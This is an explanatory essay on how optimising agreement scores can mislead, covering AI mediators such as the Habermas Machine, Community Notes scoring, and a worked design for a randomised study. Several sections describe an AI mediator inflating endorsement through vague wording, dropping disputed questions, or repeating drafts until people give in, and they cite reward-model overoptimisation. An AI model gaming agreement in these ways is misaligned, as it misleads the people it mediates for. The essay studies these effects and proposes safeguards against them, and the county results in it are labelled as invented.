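An organiser learns something about a group statement by asking people how far they endorse it. If the organiser then builds a system to raise that rating, a high rating becomes weaker evidence about the statement. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a reliable statistical pattern tends to break down once people try to use it for control.

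*Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of artificial agents, describes four mechanisms behind the law, which Manheim and Garrabrant had set out earlier. All four can affect endorsement:

- Regressional: the draft with the highest score is often one whose score is too high by mistake.
- Extremal: people usually endorse drafts that deal with their objections, but the very highest ratings may go to drafts that contain nothing to object to.
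- Causal: groups that reason well may also endorse their statements, but raising endorsement by some other means does not improve their reasoning.
- Adversarial: people who learn how the score works can exploit it.

### Picking the highest predicted endorsement

Suppose an AI mediator writes 16 drafts, predicts how strongly the group will endorse each one, and picks the draft with the highest predicted rating. The drafts' true ratings have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and so do the errors in the predictions. On average, the winner's predicted rating will be about 1.2 points above that of a typical draft, but its true rating will be only about 0.6 points above. Half of its apparent advantage is prediction error, because errors account for half of the variance in the predictions.

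*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that choosing the draft with the top score does little harm when scoring errors follow a normal curve, since the winner is still better than a typical draft. If very large errors are common enough, however, the top-scoring drafts can get worse as their scores rise.

Participants can correct bad predictions by rating the drafts themselves. They cannot correct a mismatch between endorsement and what the town needs. Suppose the mediator offers the five neighbours two statements:

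- "Second homes should contribute fairly to the life of our town."
- "The town should double the property tax on second homes from April, exempt inherited houses for five years, and spend the money on homes for local families."

All five rate the first statement 6 out of 7. Ana, Bruno and Chloe rate the second 7, but Dan and Elif rate it 3, so its average is 5.4. The first statement wins even if the mediator predicts every rating perfectly. But the clerk still doesn't know whom to bill, and Dan can endorse the first statement because he thinks second homes already contribute fairly.

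A model trained on these ratings would learn to write more sentences like the first. Tessler and colleagues trained the Habermas Machine to maximise endorsement, and they worry that it would produce bland statements for large groups. Outside raters found the statements it wrote for the study's small groups more informative than those of human mediators, so training for endorsement does not always produce bland statements.

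### Raising the score without better reasoning

The most obvious way to raise an agreement score is to word the statement vaguely. An organiser can detect this by asking people privately what the statement commits the town to. If Ana and Dan both endorsed it, but Ana answers "a new tax" and Dan answers "nothing new", they still disagree about the policy.

The evidence that vague wording helps groups agree is mixed. In the description game from *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, players reached about equally strong agreement whether AI agents made up an eighth or three quarters of the group. With few agents, 80 per cent of the agreed expressions compared the abstract shape to something real, such as a sitting rabbit. With many, only 5 per cent did, and players mostly listed triangles and squares. The paper calls these descriptions more abstract and less informative. But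 the number of ideas for a given length of text fell by only 2 per cent, and a list of shapes can be precise. For political statements, the study of ambiguity in four Pol.is datasets found that vague wording did not raise agreement across groups.

A mediator can also leave out the disputed question. The neighbours would all endorse a statement that the town needs more homes if it didn't mention the tax. To check for this, the organiser should list the disputed questions before the mediator writes anything, then see which ones the statement answers.

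Repetition may also raise endorsement. If the mediator keeps presenting revised drafts, Dan may eventually say yes because he wants to go home. In the description game, which lasted 40 rounds, people at first resisted wording from partners they took to be AI, but gradually gave way as that wording became the group's norm. Endorsement that rises from round to round without any new argument or concession in the drafts is a warning sign. The organiser can also show the last draft to people who started with the same opinions but missed the earlier rounds. If they endorse it much less, going through those rounds probably raised the score. People may also have learned something in the earlier rounds, so the organiser should ask those who changed their minds what persuaded them.

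Easier topics raise the average rate of agreement, even if people discuss each topic just as they did before. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) gives publication rates by topic for Community Notes, the system on X in which volunteers write corrections to misleading posts and rate one another's. The system publishes a note only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. By June 2026 it had published 27.2 per cent of notes on scams and 6.7 per cent of notes on immigration. At those rates, a platform whose notes were split equally between the two subjects would publish about 17 per cent of them. If nine in ten were about scams, it would publish about 25 per cent, although its raters would agree no more often on either subject. Separate results for each topic would show that the increase came from the mix of topics.

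Agreement also rises when the participants are more alike. If Dan and Elif stay at home, the three remaining neighbours all agree. The organiser should therefore report how far apart people's views were in the first survey and which side any dropouts were on.

### Four rules for choosing a statement

The choice between the neighbours' two statements also depends on how the system combines their ratings. For the last rule in the table, the two camps are supporters and opponents of the tax, and a rating of 5 or more counts as agreement.

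| Rule | Vague statement | Specific proposal | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average | 6 | 5.4 | Vague |
| Highest rating from the least satisfied member | 6 | 3 | Vague |
| Ranked choice, head to head | 2 votes | 3 votes | Specific |
| Highest agreement in the less favourable camp | 100% | 0% | Vague |

Bakker and colleagues tried versions of the first two rules in the system that preceded the Habermas Machine. Tessler and colleagues describe these versions as ranging from equal weight for everyone to counting only the most dissenting participant. The second rule protects Dan, but it also gives him a veto, which he could use by giving every draft except his favourite a rating of 1.

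Ranked choice, which the Habermas Machine uses, picks the specific proposal because three neighbours prefer it. The rankings don't record how strongly Dan and Elif object. The method prevents a bland result only when a majority wants something definite. If Chloe came to prefer the vague statement, it would win 3–2.

None of these rules measures whether a statement is specific, but a specific statement can still win. Suppose another draft doubles the tax but exempts both inherited houses and owners who live on the rent, and the neighbours rate it 7, 7, 6, 6 and 6. It would beat the vague statement on the average and in a head-to-head vote, and tie on the other two rules. But the mediator has to find this compromise, which is harder than writing a vague sentence.

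### Looking for agreement across camps

Pol.is and Community Notes both look for agreement between people who usually disagree. Pol.is groups like-minded voters and highlights the statements that the groups agree on and those that divide them. A reader who looks only at the shared statements may miss the main dispute, which still appears among the divisive ones.

Community Notes has to decide which notes to publish. It converts each rating to a number (1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful) and fits this formula to all of them:

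predicted rating = baseline + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's position × note's position)

The algorithm works out the positions from the ratings, without data on anyone's politics. It places raters who judge notes alike close together. If only one side likes a note, the note's position explains most of the approval. Position can't explain approval from both sides, so the algorithm attributes that to helpfulness. In the basic version, X publishes a note when its helpfulness score reaches 0.40. The current system adds other models and checks.

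Suppose 90 raters have a position of 1 and ten have a position of −1, and the baseline plus leniency is 0.3 for all of them. All 90 rate a note helpful, and all ten rate it unhelpful. A helpfulness of 0.2 and a note position of 0.5 fit these ratings exactly:

- for the 90: 0.3 + 0.2 + (1 × 0.5) = 1
- for the ten: 0.3 + 0.2 + (−1 × 0.5) = 0

X does not publish the note, although 90 per cent of raters found it helpful. If 80 per cent of the raters on each side had found it helpful, the note's position would be 0 and its helpfulness 0.5, and X would publish it. The real algorithm also pulls its estimates toward zero, especially for notes with few ratings.

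Until the end of February 2022, X used a majority rule under which a note needed about 84 per cent of its raters to find it helpful, so the first note would have passed. Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, compared the months before and after X dropped this rule. The estimated positions of raters and notes became less sharply divided into two camps, including among raters active in both periods. Negative ratings between contributors rose from 32 to 39 per cent of interactions, but followed the division between camps less closely.

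This is encouraging, though the study could not separate the new rule's effect from that of other changes on the platform. The evidence on quality is weaker. Ten independent evaluators judged 160 notes and gave those from after the change a higher average score (28.8 against 15.5), but the difference could be due to chance. Fewer notes also received a verdict under the new rule.

### What Community Notes leaves unpublished

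Most notes never get a verdict. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, analysed all the notes proposed by March 2025. Of those that called a post misleading, X published 12 per cent and judged 3 per cent unhelpful. The other 85 per cent lacked enough ratings from people with different views. Notes about elections did worse than other notes from the same weeks:

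| Election | Election notes published | All notes published |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

These figures do not show how many good notes X withheld, because elections may also attract more bad ones. But the system does sometimes withhold corrections of plain falsehoods. Agreement across camps is a poor test of truth when one camp does not want to accept the correction. DiResta's *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* describes a false claim from June 2026 that the candidate Spencer Pratt had received none of 24,000 newly counted votes. Users wrote about fifty notes to correct it, and none appeared.

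The result also depends on which divisions among raters the algorithm measures. Community Notes gives each rater a single position, which mostly reflects left and right. Andreou and Sirivianos found a second division in the ratings, which they interpret as trust in institutions. Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided left from right, X had published 71.5 per cent of those that caused the least disagreement on the second division, but only 11.7 per cent of those that caused the most. Adding the second division to the formula would let X see that one group of raters found the more divisive notes helpful, but it would not by itself get those notes published, since their helpfulness scores would stay low.

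AI models now write some Community Notes. According to R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, X published 18.0 per cent of AI-written notes between September 2025 and March 2026, compared with 8.9 per cent of human ones. This comparison overstates the AI models' advantage, because about 18 per cent of the human notes argued that a post was not misleading, a kind of note that X does not intend to display and that AI writers cannot submit. Leaving those out would raise the human figure to at most 10.8 per cent. The remaining gap may exist because the AI notes are better, because they deal with easier posts, or because raters like their neutral tone.

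Even so, Community Notes has one advantage over a mediator that must always produce a group statement. It can leave a note unpublished when it finds no agreement across camps, whereas the mediator may resort to a vague statement. ISD's *The trust consensus paradox* finds that people across the political spectrum appear to trust the notes, but that the features that earn this trust also limit the system on polarising subjects.

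### Scoring people on whether they agree

In September 2022, X began to score raters as well as notes. A rater's score rises when their rating matches the final verdict and falls when it does not, and newcomers need a minimum score before they can write notes. Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, argue that this encourages people to predict the verdict instead of giving their own judgment. In their model,

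reported rating = ρ × own judgment + (1 − ρ) × expected verdict

where ρ is the weight people give to their own judgment. Suppose someone privately rates a note 0.2 but expects a verdict of 0.8. If ρ is 0.5, they report 0.5, and the algorithm sees less disagreement than there is.

After X introduced the scores, ratings changed in the way this model predicts. The share of raters on the minority side fell from 41.6 to 36.2 per cent, and those who remained moved closer to the centre. Controversial notes also fell as a share of the notes minority raters rated, by 7.5 percentage points relative to the change among other raters. If raters avoid controversial notes, a system can stop dealing with disputed questions without anyone deciding that it should.

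But Bertani and colleagues treat a similar movement toward the centre, a few months earlier, as a sign that raters had become less partisan. Among 1,202 people who rated notes before and after the scores arrived, the correlation between their ratings and how well their position matched the note's fell from 0.79 to 0.53. They may have been guessing the verdict or judging the notes more fairly. The shift away from controversial notes favours guessing, because a fairer rater has no obvious reason to avoid them. Still, X changed other things at around the same time, including its definition of helpfulness.

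Alimohammadi and colleagues propose giving more weight to raters whose ratings are consistent, given their position, even if they usually disagree with the verdict. Their method predicted later ratings somewhat better than X's. It removes the reward for guessing the verdict, though a rater who automatically rejects everything from the other side also counts as consistent. At a town meeting, the organiser should not pay participants or mediators according to how much the group agrees.

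### When a high score is good news

Tessler and colleagues offer two replies to the charge that the Habermas Machine pursues agreement for its own sake. The first is that people may endorse a statement because they see it as the outcome of a fair process, including a "settled disagreement", even if it does not fully match their own view. The second is that people need some agreement before they can act together.

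The first reply is right about some statements. Suppose the mediator writes: "We agree that the town needs homes for local families. Three of us want to tax second homes, and two oppose the tax because it is unfair to people who inherit." All five neighbours rate this 6 out of 7 as a fair record of their discussion, and they remain split 3–2 in a secret ballot. These results are good evidence of settled disagreement, because the statement describes the dispute and nobody had to change position to endorse it.

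The evidence is much weaker when the survey asks whether people personally agree with the statement, as Tessler and colleagues' did. A 6 from Dan could then mean that he accepts the tax, accepts the record or finds nothing to object to. The organiser should ask about the record and the policy separately, and check that people are reading closely by showing some of them a version that gets the dispute wrong.

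The need to act is a strong reason to reach a decision, but a poor reason to settle for a vague statement. If the neighbours agree that second homes should "contribute fairly", they will have the same dispute again when the clerk drafts the tax. Vague agreement can still be useful if it keeps both sides talking, as long as nobody reports it as support for a policy.

### Safeguards

The organiser should keep at least one measure that the system never uses to write or select statements. For example, people who were not at the meeting could read a statement and say what the town would do differently. The organiser then lets the mediator choose from more and more drafts and watches both scores. The results might look like this:

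| Drafts to choose from | Average endorsement | Readers who correctly say what would change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 60% |
| 4 | 5.5 | 68% |
| 16 | 5.9 | 64% |
| 64 | 6.1 | 51% |

Here the organiser should stop at four drafts, although endorsement keeps rising. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used the same approach on language models, optimising them against one score and checking them with a separate "gold" score. The gold score did not keep rising with the first. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the typical pattern as improvement up to a threshold, then decline. If the organiser starts to choose mediators by the readers' results, those results become a target too, and the organiser needs a new measure.

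User satisfaction is a poor choice for the separate measure. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position: AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, point out that people may prefer agreement to productive disagreement, so a satisfaction score could reward the same bland statements.

Specificity works better as an entry requirement than as part of the score. A draft should go to a vote only if it answers every question on the list of disputes or records that the group disagrees about it. For the tax, the list might include who pays, how much, who is exempt and where the money goes. Without the list, a mediator could meet the requirement with precise details that nobody disputes, such as the date of the first bill.

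The organiser should also report dissent alongside agreement. The ratings 7, 7, 7, 3 and 3 show a divided group, but their average of 5.4 looks like mild approval. The report should name any disputed questions the group left unresolved.

Finally, the organiser should ask people again later, because agreement can depend on who has responded so far. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) finds that notes X displayed and later withdrew had lost support because of ratings from the other side. A town statement may also lose support once more residents read it. The best time to ask again is after the details are known. If Dan still endorses "contribute fairly" after he has seen the first tax bill, his rating means much more than it did on the night.

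## Designing a study that can tell the causes apart

An organiser can combine most of these checks in one study. Suppose the county around the neighbours' town is considering the same tax on second homes and wants to try an AI-mediated forum on it. The county and its results are invented, but the sample sizes come from standard formulas.

A week before the event, residents privately rate the tax from 0 (strongly against) to 100 (strongly in favour), give their reasons and answer some factual questions. They all agree to be online on the same Tuesday evening. Once they have logged in, software assigns each person at random to one of five arms:

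- Survey only: people receive nothing about the tax.
- Briefing: people read a balanced briefing alone.
- Tally: people read the briefing and learn how many of nine other residents support the tax.
- Reasons: people read the briefing and the reasons that nine other residents gave, without names or numbers.
- Discussion: people read the briefing, then discuss the tax in groups of ten with an AI mediator that drafts a group statement.

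Everyone privately rates the tax again at the end of the evening and four weeks later. The county can give the survey-only arm an unrelated task so that the evening is equally long for everyone. Li and colleagues used a video. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), the control group chatted with an AI model about travel, which also controlled for any effect of simply talking to a chatbot.

*The Failings of Conventional Mediation Analysis and a Design-Based Alternative* calls this approach implicit-mediation analysis. Researchers add and remove parts of the treatment. Luskin and colleagues instead measured possible causes in Manchester and put them in a regression. The tally arm has a precedent in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026), where participants saw a short summary of other people's judgments on a dilemma but no reasons for them.

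### What each subtraction estimates

The main outcome is a convergence score, which measures how much closer a person's rating moves to their arm's average. Suppose Dan's rating rises from 20 to 40 while his arm's average rises from 55 to 60. His distance from the average falls from 35 to 20, so he scores 15. The county averages these scores within each arm, then subtracts one arm's average score from another's.

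| Subtraction | What it estimates |
|---|---|
| Briefing − survey only | The effect of reading the briefing |
| Tally − briefing | The effect of knowing how many others support the tax |
| Reasons − briefing | The effect of others' reasons, and of any positions they reveal |
| Discussion − reasons | What the meeting adds: live exchange, social pressure, the mediator's wording and knowing who thinks what |
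| Discussion − briefing | The effect of the whole meeting |

The effects of the tally and the reasons may not add up to the effect of the meeting. Reasons reveal positions, since anyone who reads that the tax is "unfair to people who inherit" knows that at least one person has an objection to it. The county can limit this by showing each distinct reason once, however many people gave it. It should also ask everyone in the briefing, tally and reasons arms to guess how many of nine other residents support the tax. If people in the reasons arm guess much more accurately than people who read only the briefing, they have inferred the tally from the reasons.

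Effects can also weaken or strengthen each other. Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, randomly assigned 181 people to an AI interview about their own experiences, an interactive display of other people's views, both or neither. The display alone raised people's sense of having learned something by 0.93 standard deviations, and the interview alone by 0.47. The two together raised it by an estimated 0.68, which is less than the display alone and less than the 1.40 sum of the separate effects. With fewer than 50 people in each condition, the exact figures are uncertain.

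Psychologists have long disagreed about whether something similar happens with positions and reasons. In 1977, G. Sanders and R. S. Baron argued that people shift their positions because they compare themselves with others, and that arguments make this easier. The reply, *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization*, argued that arguments were enough to explain the shift.

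The county's five arms cannot settle this, because nobody receives both the tally and the reasons without a discussion. A sixth arm would fill the gap, but estimating an interaction requires a much larger sample. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) explains that an interaction's standard error is twice that of a main effect. If the interaction is also half as large as the main effect, the study needs 4 × 4 = 16 times as many people. Most organisers would do better to leave out the sixth arm.

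### How many people the study needs

The county expects convergence scores to have a standard deviation of 20 points and wants to detect a difference of 4 points, or 0.2 standard deviations. According to MRC CBU's *Sample sizes for testing differences in an unpaired t-test*, a table from a research unit in Cambridge, this takes 393 people per arm. With that many, a real difference of 0.2 has an 80 per cent chance of reaching statistical significance. A difference of 0.3 takes only 175 people per arm, but one of 0.1 takes 1,568. For other sizes, the unit's *A quick guide to choice of sample sizes for Cohen's effect sizes* gives a rule of thumb:

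people per arm = 16 / (difference in standard deviations)² + 2

The discussion arm needs more people because members of a group influence one another. The correction is the lower half of the formula for the effective number of independent people:

1 + (group size − 1) × within-group correlation

With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45. The discussion arm therefore needs 393 × 1.45, or 570 people, in 57 groups.

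NIH's *Individually Randomized Group-Treatment Trials*, a guide from the US medical research agency, says that an arm needs this correction if its participants meet in groups or share the person who delivers the treatment. The other four arms don't need it, as long as the software draws a new set of nine residents for each person in the tally and reasons arms. If the county instead gave the same list of reasons to ten people at a time, anything unusual about that list would affect all ten, and their arm would need the correction too.

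The correlation of 0.05 is a guess. It is at the top of the usual range for public health trials, but conformity, which the county is testing for, makes group members more alike and could push it higher. At 0.2, the factor would be 2.8 and the discussion arm would need about 1,100 people. CTSpedia's *Group Randomized Study* suggests keeping the factor at 2 or below. At a correlation of 0.2, that limits groups to six people, and the arm would need 786 people. A small pilot would give the county a rough estimate of the correlation.

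The county also needs more than one mediator. NIH warns that when a single person delivers the treatment to everyone, no valid analysis can separate the effect of the treatment from the effect of that person. The same applies to a single AI model. The county therefore uses four models from different developers and randomly assigns 15 groups to each, which raises the discussion arm to 60 groups. With 150 people per model, the study can reliably detect only differences between two models of about 0.4 standard deviations or more. Four models are also too few to say much about AI mediators in general.

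The study now needs 2,172 people to complete it (4 × 393 + 600). Li and colleagues recruited 1,465 people and could analyse 1,173 of them. At that rate, the county should recruit about 2,700. It should also compare dropout between the arms, since people may find a discussion easier to abandon than a survey.

When planning a study like this, it is easy to count participants instead of groups. Li and colleagues' main outcome was the quality of each group's discussion, so their sample size was the number of groups, about 130 per condition. They report a better than 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.3, but according to the Cambridge table, that takes 175 groups per condition. With 130, the chance is closer to two in three, unless the background variables they adjusted for explained about a quarter of the variation between groups.

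### What to fix in advance

The county should publish these choices before the first survey, except for the list of reasons, which it completes before the event:

- The main outcome and comparison. The county picks the convergence score, and compares the reasons arm with the briefing arm. If it gave all four steps in the table equal status and applied a strict correction for four tests, it would need about 560 people per arm instead of 393.
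- The knowledge questions. Some cover true facts that residents are likely to mention but the briefing leaves out, to show what people learned from one another.
- The minority reasons to trace. Staff list them from the first survey.
- The date of the retest, and the rule that people count in the arm they were assigned to, even if they left early.

The date matters because conformity can fade quickly. In *Conformity to the opinions of other people* (2014), participants rated how attractive faces were, saw a peer group's ratings, and rated the faces again between one day and three months later. The peer group's influence lasted no more than three days. According to MindBlog's *An opinion due to social conformity lasts only a few days* (2014), the participants were 22 students. People may keep a view about a tax longer than a view about a stranger's face, so the county waits four weeks.

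It also helps to write down what each explanation predicts. *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* reports two experiments in which 455 undergraduates formed groups made up of two opposed camps. The gap between the camps should have grown if people mainly compared themselves with others, and shrunk if they mainly responded to arguments. It shrank a great deal, which counts against the comparison theory. But conformity could also have narrowed the gap, so the county should make predictions for every cause it wants to rule out.

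### Reading the results

| Pattern | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The survey-only arm converges as much as the others | Outside events, or answering the survey twice |
| The briefing arm converges as much as the discussion arm | The briefing was probably enough |
| The reasons arm converges more than the briefing arm and knows more, and both gains last | Evidence |
| The tally arm converges more than the briefing arm, but this fades by the private retest | Pressure to fit in |
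| Groups end with different average support depending on their mediator | Steering |
| Only the discussion arm converges, with no difference between mediators | Live exchange, pressure in the room or a lean that all the mediators share |
| The tally and reasons arms both converge, and the reasons give away the tally | Unclear |

The explanation for the tally arm is the least certain of these. People in that arm answer in private, so they have little reason to pretend. The researchers who ran the face-rating experiment concluded that conformity had briefly changed what people really thought. A fading effect is therefore good evidence that people followed the headcount, but weaker evidence that they felt pressure to. If the effect lasts, they may have taken the others' support as a sign that the tax is a good idea.

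To claim that an effect has faded, the county has to test the drop itself. Finding that the effect is no longer significant is not enough, and Data Colada, a blog about research methods, lists that shortcut among the reasons studies so often seem to find interactions.

Suppose the county gets these invented results:

| Arm | Convergence that evening | Convergence four weeks later | Facts correct that evening |
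|---|---|---|---|
| Survey only | 2 | 2 | 41% |
| Briefing | 4 | 4 | 55% |
| Tally | 10 | 6 | 55% |
| Reasons | 12 | 8 | 63% |
| Discussion | 13 | 8 | 62% |

Compared with the briefing, the tally raised convergence that evening by 6 points, the reasons by 8 and the whole meeting by 9, each with a margin of error of about 3 points. The effects of the tally and the reasons add up to 14 points, which is 5 more than the effect of the meeting. The margin of error on that gap is about 4 points, so the two effects probably overlap.

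These results leave the cause of the convergence unclear. People in the reasons arm learned facts that the briefing had left out, which suggests that evidence changed their views. But the tally produced almost as much convergence without teaching anyone anything, and half of the reasons arm's advantage over the briefing arm had disappeared after four weeks. Suppose also that 78 per cent of people in the reasons arm correctly guessed which side most of the nine were on, compared with 54 per cent in the briefing arm. Some of them may have worked out the majority view from the reasons and followed it.

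The county should then report that the forum brought opinions closer together by 9 points more than the briefing did, and that about 4 of those points lasted. It can add that people who only read others' reasons converged about as much, so neither pressure in the room nor a persuasive mediator is needed to explain the result. It should say that both learning and conformity probably contributed, and that the study cannot show how much each did. The ratings from four weeks later are the better guide for the tax decision. In a follow-up, the county could show equal numbers of reasons for and against, which would make the majority harder to guess.

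### If there is money for only one extra arm

A town that is already holding a mediated discussion and can afford only one comparison group should usually choose the reasons arm. It costs little because the town can collect the reasons in the first survey and send them to people at home with the briefing. It is also the best single check on the meeting itself. If the people at home converge by 12 points and the people at the meeting by 13, the town can explain the agreement without pressure in the room or the mediator's wording. If the people at home converge by only 4 points, something about the meeting made a large difference, and the town should read the transcripts and compare the mediators.

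With only this arm, the town can't tell whether the reasons, the briefing or answering the survey twice influenced the people at home. A town that mainly wants to know whether the event changed anything should choose a survey-only arm.

| Smallest difference the town can reliably detect | People at home | Groups of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 standard deviations | 393 | 57 |
| 0.3 standard deviations | 175 | 26 |
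| 0.5 standard deviations | 64 | 10 |

These figures again assume a within-group correlation of 0.05. With ten groups, the town would probably miss a difference of 4 or 5 points on the county's scale, so a null result would not prove that the meeting had no effect.

The town can also use several of the county's other checks at very little cost. It can assign people to groups and groups to mediators at random, collect every rating in private, include a short quiz and send out a retest. If it has two topics, it can randomise their order, as the New Haven organisers did, and may not need to recruit anyone extra.
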